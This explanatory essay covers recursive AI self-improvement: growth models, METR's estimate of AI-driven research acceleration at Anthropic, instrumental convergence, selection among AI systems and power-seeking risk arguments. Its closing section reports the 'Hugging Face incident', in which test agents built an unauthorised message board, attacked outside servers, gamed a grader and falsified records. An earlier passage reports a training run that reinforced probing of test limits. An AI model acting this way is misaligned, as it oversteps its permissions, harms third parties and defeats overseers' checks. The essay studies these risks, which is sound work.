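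Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, because a trick that works on a small model can fail on a big one. They counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, and estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an intelligence explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

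Neither figure is conclusive. The study has only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. It also assumes, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption weakens the second result most, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant throughout the period. The data also end before AI systems did much of the research themselves, so they cannot show whether AI will be better than people at learning from small experiments.

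A bottleneck may also arrive too late to be reassuring. Davidson's blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83, slightly too low for a runaway explosion. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress by only about 30 times, but that would still fit about 30 years of software progress into one year.

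Better software is only one source of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from using more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the recent pace of progress.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Work that AI cannot do could also be an obstacle. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, and nothing else could go ahead in the meantime, research could never become more than ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an explosion can still happen if people automate both software and hardware research quickly enough. They have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

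*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds these tasks into the growth model. Standard versions of the model imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

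An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own value of r, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion happens.

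Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure comes mainly from the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and the efficiency figure mainly from the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. He drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times to allow for uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

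A more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so it is the likely bottleneck. Better evidence about efficiency would also help most, because published estimates of its progress differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to research, which could make one more likely.

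An AI that redesigns itself also needs a reliable way to tell whether the new version is better. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), calls this the evaluation problem. DeepMind's AlphaZero could reach superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself because the rules of chess determine who wins. General intelligence has no such score, and a self-improvement loop that relied on flawed tests might stall or produce systems that were good only at passing the tests. AI research has an advantage because AI can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient. Biology depends on slower and noisier experiments, so a loop could produce superhuman AI researchers well before superhuman biologists.

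### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who defend it, do not overcome the reasons for doubt.

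*Summary*, an online digest of the paper, gives several of those reasons. The claim that growth will stay exponential or hyperbolic for a long time is extraordinary, so Thorstad thinks it deserves very little confidence without extraordinary evidence. Spending on drug and agricultural research also shows that research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Even if each round of self-improvement is only slightly harder than the last, the added difficulty compounds over many rounds.

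Thorstad is right about compounding, but it can speed progress up as well as slow it down. In the growth model, β already represents the increasing difficulty of research. When λ was 0.4 and β was 0.6, each doubling took 15% longer than the last. With the values reversed, each took 13% less time. Ruling out an explosion therefore requires showing not only that ideas get harder to find, but that this difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce.

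Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with Moore's law, the trend towards more powerful chips. Sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but a company with enough computers could run 18 times as many AI researchers within weeks or even hours. The AI researchers would still need to carry out experiments, so this answers only part of the objection.

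Another reply is to defend a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper answering recent philosophical critics, describes the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. This standard is much easier to meet than Thorstad's, which requires a huge increase in intelligence. Someone could accept Thorstad's conclusion and still expect dangerously fast progress, such as a decade's worth in a single year.

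The evidence on r does not meet the standard Thorstad sets. Most of the intervals include values below 1, and the more favourable calculations leave out shortages of computing power. But it also gives little support for very low confidence in an explosion, since plausible values lie on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

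Watching for an explosion to begin may not settle the disagreement in time. Ord shows that a short period of accelerating growth is not enough to tell whether an explosion is under way, because the outcome depends on how the returns change later. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### What the loop adds to the risk

Faster progress leaves people less time to respond. After the last Comet crash in April 1954, Britain took 27 months to revise its rule on fatigue testing. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as today, 27 months would bring more than 20 years of progress at the present rate, and regulators would be writing rules for systems that had long since been replaced.

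AI could speed up safety work too, so the effect on risk depends mainly on whether it would speed up dangers more. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are largely digital. They worry more about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

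Self-improvement could also remove the warnings that people normally get from less dangerous versions of a technology. Bostrom acknowledged that people can learn about an existential risk from milder examples of the same hazard. Moderately capable AI systems could provide such examples by causing harm that people survive and study. Ord points out that self-improvement would increase the jump in capability between releases. A company that released one model a year might skip the systems whose failures would have been most instructive.

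Misalignment could also become harder to correct. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, one misaligned system might deliberately corrupt every later system, for example by tampering with its training data. Retraining would then be a less reliable fix, because the tools used for it could carry the same fault. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the opportunity and expertise to spot such problems.

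If AI improves itself, a small lead could become a large one. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months behind its rival would be missing what would take 30 months at today's pace. Ord expects this to favour a single winner. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. The gap would be smaller if new methods leaked or spread quickly.

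AI that improves itself would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, let alone an existential one. An AI company could use its systems to build better ones, test each new system thoroughly and stop if it found a problem. In terms of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, self-improvement makes a catastrophe more likely if it moves faster than safety work, and makes recovery less likely if it leaves people with less time, knowledge or control.

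Ord's results also suggest how people might keep the loop under control. A compulsory testing period would set a minimum time between generations, like the three months in Solomonoff's example. This would not be enough by itself, because growth can still accelerate if each turn brings a larger improvement than the last. The possible restrictions Ord lists include pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels and a limit on how much capability may increase each month, which would restrict the size of the steps as well as their frequency.

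### Other routes to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement may not be the only way to reach superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues define as AI more capable than large organisations of people. They describe three other routes to it from AGI, so preventing recursive self-improvement might not prevent all the dangers that depend on superintelligence.

One way to make AI more capable is to keep increasing the scale of existing methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together these multiply the effective amount of computing by about 10 every year, or 1,000 times in three years. Most of the trends behind this estimate began while people were doing nearly all the research. The trends could slow if investors became unwilling to pay or energy ran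 short, and suitable training text may run out this decade. It is also unclear how much each increase in computing would improve AI's abilities.

Another route is a new approach to AI, such as a different neural network design or a method that learns from far less data. People could discover one without help from AI. Nobody can forecast when, but Genewein and colleagues think researchers would look harder for one if existing methods stopped improving.

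Superintelligence could also emerge from a large group of AGI systems. They might divide up work like employees of a company and achieve things none could do alone, even if no single system was cleverer than a person. They could also exchange information much faster than human colleagues. But Genewein and colleagues do not know how many kinds of problem such groups could solve, or whether near-identical systems would gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

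None of these routes is certain to work, but if even one does, superintelligence would not require self-improvement. The routes can also reinforce one another. More computing power would allow more AI researchers to run, and those researchers might find the new approach that people had missed. Self-improvement therefore matters mainly because it could shorten the time to superintelligence from decades to years, or from years to months. A ban on automated AI research would give people more time, but how much would depend on how quickly computing power grew and what human researchers discovered.

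## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The growth model leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. AI companies already use AI for part of that research, so researchers can check whether their progress has sped up. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which opened many of its internal records to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

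### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

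The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly these scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating them from the day most employees could use them. Without them, the scores could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend.

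METR's estimates vary with the method:

| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks varies. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone cannot rule out a very small acceleration. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 could be because Anthropic's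 earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable commercial motive, and may also be a reasonable safety motive if AI research is dangerous. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, which not everyone on its own team shared.

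The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's models have improved as quickly at that.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power as an explanation for the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress had doubled, this would mean that without AI's help it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

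The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. Nobody ran an experiment in which some Anthropic teams worked without AI, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation are redacted.

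Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. If AI helped Anthropic's researchers produce more ideas, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling computing power as well makes it twice as fast. Some of the acceleration that seems to come from AI may therefore come from the extra computing power. Tadepalli's argument depends on how much computing power Anthropic added for research, and an incentive to add it is only indirect evidence that it did. Still, METR's finding about training does not settle how much Anthropic added for research, because training and research can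 use different amounts of computing power.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. Anthropic's progress showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so it may have gained the same benefit a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which raises doubt about whether they explain Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

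This explanation is compatible with much of METR's account, since METR also thinks that other causes mattered in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has kept progress fast since then. The published scores cannot distinguish between them, because either a new training method or help from AI could produce a steeper line.

The scores are also consistent with a smaller effect. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. On this reading, using Mythos inside Anthropic caused a moderate acceleration, and part of the apparent doubling was a one-off gain.

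### AI-written code and faster research

Anthropic's figures on programming are much more dramatic than METR's estimate. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing over 90% of the company's code. In its essay *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic says that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

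Even if AI writes a large share of a company's code, research may not be much faster. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week programming and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The same work now takes 64% of a week, so the researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done. The company's models may still not improve 1.6 times as fast, because the researcher may have to wait for a training run to finish and many of the extra experiments may find nothing useful. The share of code written by AI also doesn't distinguish between replacing an hour of typing and replacing a month of difficult design.

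Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids some of these problems but creates others. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. According to The Decoder, their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal polls in October, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

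METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It said that the sample was small, the wording and answer options were poor, and previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought the survey was weak evidence for this. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

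An experiment can measure the effect on a single task more reliably. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each participant eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

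The random assignment makes it much more likely that the newer model caused the difference. But this was a pilot with one task, whose result was easy to measure. It also compared two AI models, so it did not measure how much faster people worked with AI than without it.

### Evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to the company's faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping to build its successors, whether it assists human scientists or works alone. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, however. A company can release models more often without making each one much better,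 and as ideas become harder to find, it may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its old pace.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist released a different kind of evidence, the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies first train a model to predict a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and later teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. Log-perplexity measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their progress and agree on safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the measurements would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

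overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take about six months.

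Gains in prediction don't convert simply into gains in ability, so OpenAI's models are not necessarily becoming more capable seven times as fast. The measurements also don't identify the cause, because larger models, more computing power, better data and better methods can all improve prediction, whether or not AI helped to develop them. Pachocki said that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so even OpenAI presents it as a future possibility.

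Reasoning models, which nostalgebraist offers as the explanation, cannot directly account for the 2026 change in the OpenAI data, because reasoning at length does not reduce a model's log-perplexity. At OpenAI, at least, something else has sped up since reasoning models arrived. It could be AI assistance or an ordinary improvement in how the company trains its models.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

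Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" its progress. It appears in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
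- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below twofold and saying that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

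By early November, Anthropic was saying in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. METR's central estimate supports her view, but its plausible range extends well below two. Tadepalli's argument also makes the second condition harder to judge, because more computing power for research may explain much of the change.

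The threshold is useful because it gives people something to check before AI can do research alone. But crossing it would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because a company could then continue at a steady pace, twice as fast as before.

### Could the acceleration compound?

Cotra argues that the doubling METR found is more alarming than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three for the total to double from two to four. With somewhat different starting shares, Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

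Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to researchers living through ten days of work for each day that passes outside.

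Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support, because METR had good reason to distrust the polls and Cotra's figure is very uncertain. Her estimate also depends on how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments. If computing power grew in proportion to researchers' labour, in Cotra's simple model both would need to increase only 2 to 3 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

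By her "naive" extrapolation, the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year if it compounds. People might have that little time if the loop is strong enough, but METR's published data do not establish that it is. The data show that scores rose faster after October 2025 than before, but not that each new model increased the pace again.

There are still reasons to take the possibility seriously. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion. Some well-informed forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

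Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that Cotra's extrapolation combines. One is how soon AI will be able to do all AI research. The other is whether progress would then keep accelerating without additional computing power. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had expected, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, and examines three links in the loop to explain why:

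- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have produced a large increase in useful labour.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** He finds this link somewhat stronger, because progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of computing power. But that shortage could still come later, and some new methods may work only on models too large to train without more computers.
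- **More research effort produces better AI.** Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, because some recent progress, including gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

Davidson's conclusion about the second link assumes that labour accelerated while computing power grew at its usual rate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, the doubling would be weaker evidence against a bottleneck, because it would not show how far labour alone can increase progress. The first link would also be weaker, because less of the acceleration would have come from AI's labour. But Tadepalli's argument does little to weaken the case that AI is helping at all.

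Anthropic's recent progress is good evidence that people working with AI can improve AI faster than they could before. An intelligence explosion driven by software would require the gains to keep growing after people stopped contributing and computing power stopped increasing. No company has tested whether they would. Anthropic's staff described early signs of AI working more independently on some parts of training, but people still do much of the research and the company's computing power is still growing.

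Even if the loop is too weak to cause an explosion, Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks would still be more than people could handle.

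## Why would AI act against people, and could it be switched off?

If AI speeds up its own development, people may have less time to correct a dangerous system, but neither speed nor ability on its own makes a system dangerous. A chess program that became a thousand times better would still have no reason to harm its opponent. Anyone who expects AI to act against people has to explain where the motive would come from. The two main proposals are instrumental convergence, the idea that seeking power helps with almost any goal, and natural selection, the idea that selection favours AI systems that seek power.

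### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced AI would tend to protect itself and its goal, and would resist any change to that goal, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so an AI would not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent.

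Suppose an AI system's only aim is to finish a long calculation, and it has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running. Someone is about to switch it off. Its chance of finishing is zero if it lets this happen, and 9% if it resists and resistance works one time in ten. A system that compared only these two numbers would resist.

Resources can cause conflict in the same way. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it.

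Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proving that in many simple environments, most goals make it best to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem describes perfect planners, which today's AI systems are not. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more resources or a longer running time could help a system, but that whether it seeks them depends on its design and constraints.

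A commenter on the blog of Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who doubts many AI risk arguments, proposes that every goal should hold only "until further notice", so that an authorised person can always cancel it. The system in the example above would then lose nothing by stopping. But a planner with this goal might still benefit from preventing anyone from giving notice. Developers also cannot simply write the condition into a modern AI model, because they train it on examples and rewards, and it may learn something other than what they intended.

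### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI meets the conditions for evolution. AI systems differ from one another, and some spread more widely than others. New systems also resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code and data or train one model to imitate another.

Even a small advantage in copying compounds over generations. Suppose one version of an AI leaves 5% more copies than its rivals in every generation. After 100 generations, it will have multiplied about 130 times as much as they have (1.05^100). If it started as one copy in a hundred, it will now make up more than half of the total. How alarming this is depends on the length of a generation. The change would take a century with one product release a year, but only about four days if the software copied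 itself every hour.

Gil's version of this argument relies on AI that copies itself, but Hendrycks expects companies to do much of the selecting. A company that gives its AI more freedom may beat a more cautious rival, and systems that are good at deceiving people or avoiding replacement may last longer. People would end up with AI that has traits they did not want, even though they chose every new version.

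Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that this looks more like breeding than natural selection. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and developers could likewise keep the AI systems that are useful and obedient. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, but they deny that a competitive market is enough to make this happen.

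Breeding is a good comparison for AI training, but not a reassuring one, because breeders get the traits they select for along with any others that come with them. Farmers who bred chickens to grow quickly also got chickens with weak legs. AI developers select for high scores, and a system can get a high score by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that selected for success at tasks and contributed to one of the company's research models. During the run, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common, and the training then reinforced them, so the system also gained some skill at breaking rules.

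Breeding can therefore keep AI safe only if developers can recognise bad behaviour and select against it. They have a better chance of doing so while they still decide which systems to copy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith combined the motive with the other things that would have to go wrong in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released as a draft in 2021. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking, and that make plans based on a good understanding of the world. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

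| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% |
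| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The result depends heavily on premises 3 and 5, which concern motive and defeat. If each had a probability of 80%, the overall probability would be about 21%, and at 10% each it would be 0.3%. The first two premises have become easier to accept since 2021, because companies now compete to sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. If both were certain and the other premises kept their original probabilities, the overall probability would be about 10%.

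Premise 5 is especially hard to judge because it concerns what would happen in a world where AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. That damage would be a very clear warning, and people might respond by shutting the dangerous systems down. But the damage might also have happened because people had already lost the ability to shut them down. The calculation leaves out misuse and every other danger that does not involve AI seeking power, so it does not measure the total risk from AI.

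### Grace's gaps

Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, looks for gaps in a simpler version of the argument: superhuman AI will pursue goals, those goals will be disastrous for people, and AI will be powerful enough to achieve them. She thinks that some of the gaps may have good answers, but that the argument is incomplete without them.

One gap in the argument is that systems can pursue goals to very different degrees. The case for instrumental convergence is strongest for a system that always takes whatever action best serves a fixed aim. No physical system can fully do this, because the calculations would be too hard. Grace describes a range from an ordinary thermostat to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Useful AI systems could be much closer to the ordinary thermostat. Buyers would have a reason to prefer such systems, just as employers often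 prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

Another gap in the argument is how bad the AI's goals would be. People disagree about values too, so being ruled by an AI with slightly different values might be no worse than being ruled by another person. Some researchers argue that leaving out just one human value, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI image generators almost never do, because they learn from many examples. Grace makes an exception for a system that pretends to have the right values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

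AI systems might also care only about the near future. An investment that pays off in ten years won't help someone win a timed game of chess. Companies mostly want results within months or years, so they may have little reason to train AI to care about the distant future.

Even a hostile AI might not be powerful enough to overpower humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would still be much less capable than a whole society. The money it earned would probably go to its owner, and people could use other AI tools to narrow its lead.

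Grace published these objections in August 2022, before companies sold AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. Grace expected that if the gap about goals mattered, most demand would be for systems that only transform text or images, and training would never produce an agent by surprise. Demand has since moved towards agents. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on the separate question of whether those agents have dangerous aims.

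### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by launching tens of thousands of agents on exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents set up an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

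The agents were trying to pass an often impossible test, not to harm Hugging Face. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that an automated grader would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

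This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Almost all were looking for information about the grader, and 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining access or passwords that the group could share. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own exercises and were collecting whatever might be useful to the others.

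The agents did not put self-preservation first, however. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, because the results would help the rest of the group. Some believed their attempt had already failed, so they had little to lose. But many agents also shared discoveries that were no use to them. OpenAI suspects the unauthorised cooperation began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, which neither Omohundro's argument nor Hendrycks's would have led anyone to expect.

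Two of Grace's reassurances are also weaker when agents work as a group. Each agent had a short-term task and a limited budget, but one that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newer agent assigned the same exercise, which then directed hundreds of others. A project could therefore outlast the agents that started it. Together, the agents reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

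The evidence about hostility to people is more reassuring. Agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, but the falsifications that investigators found were small trials, apparently aimed at the grader. Some agents refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the others first, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulative.

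The agents' scruples about the attack seldom changed what they did. Many wrote that it was outside their task and then carried on. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission, then continued when another agent posted the word "GO". Only a handful considered telling a human, and none did. An AI can harm people without opposing them if it treats their rules as less important than its task.

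Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

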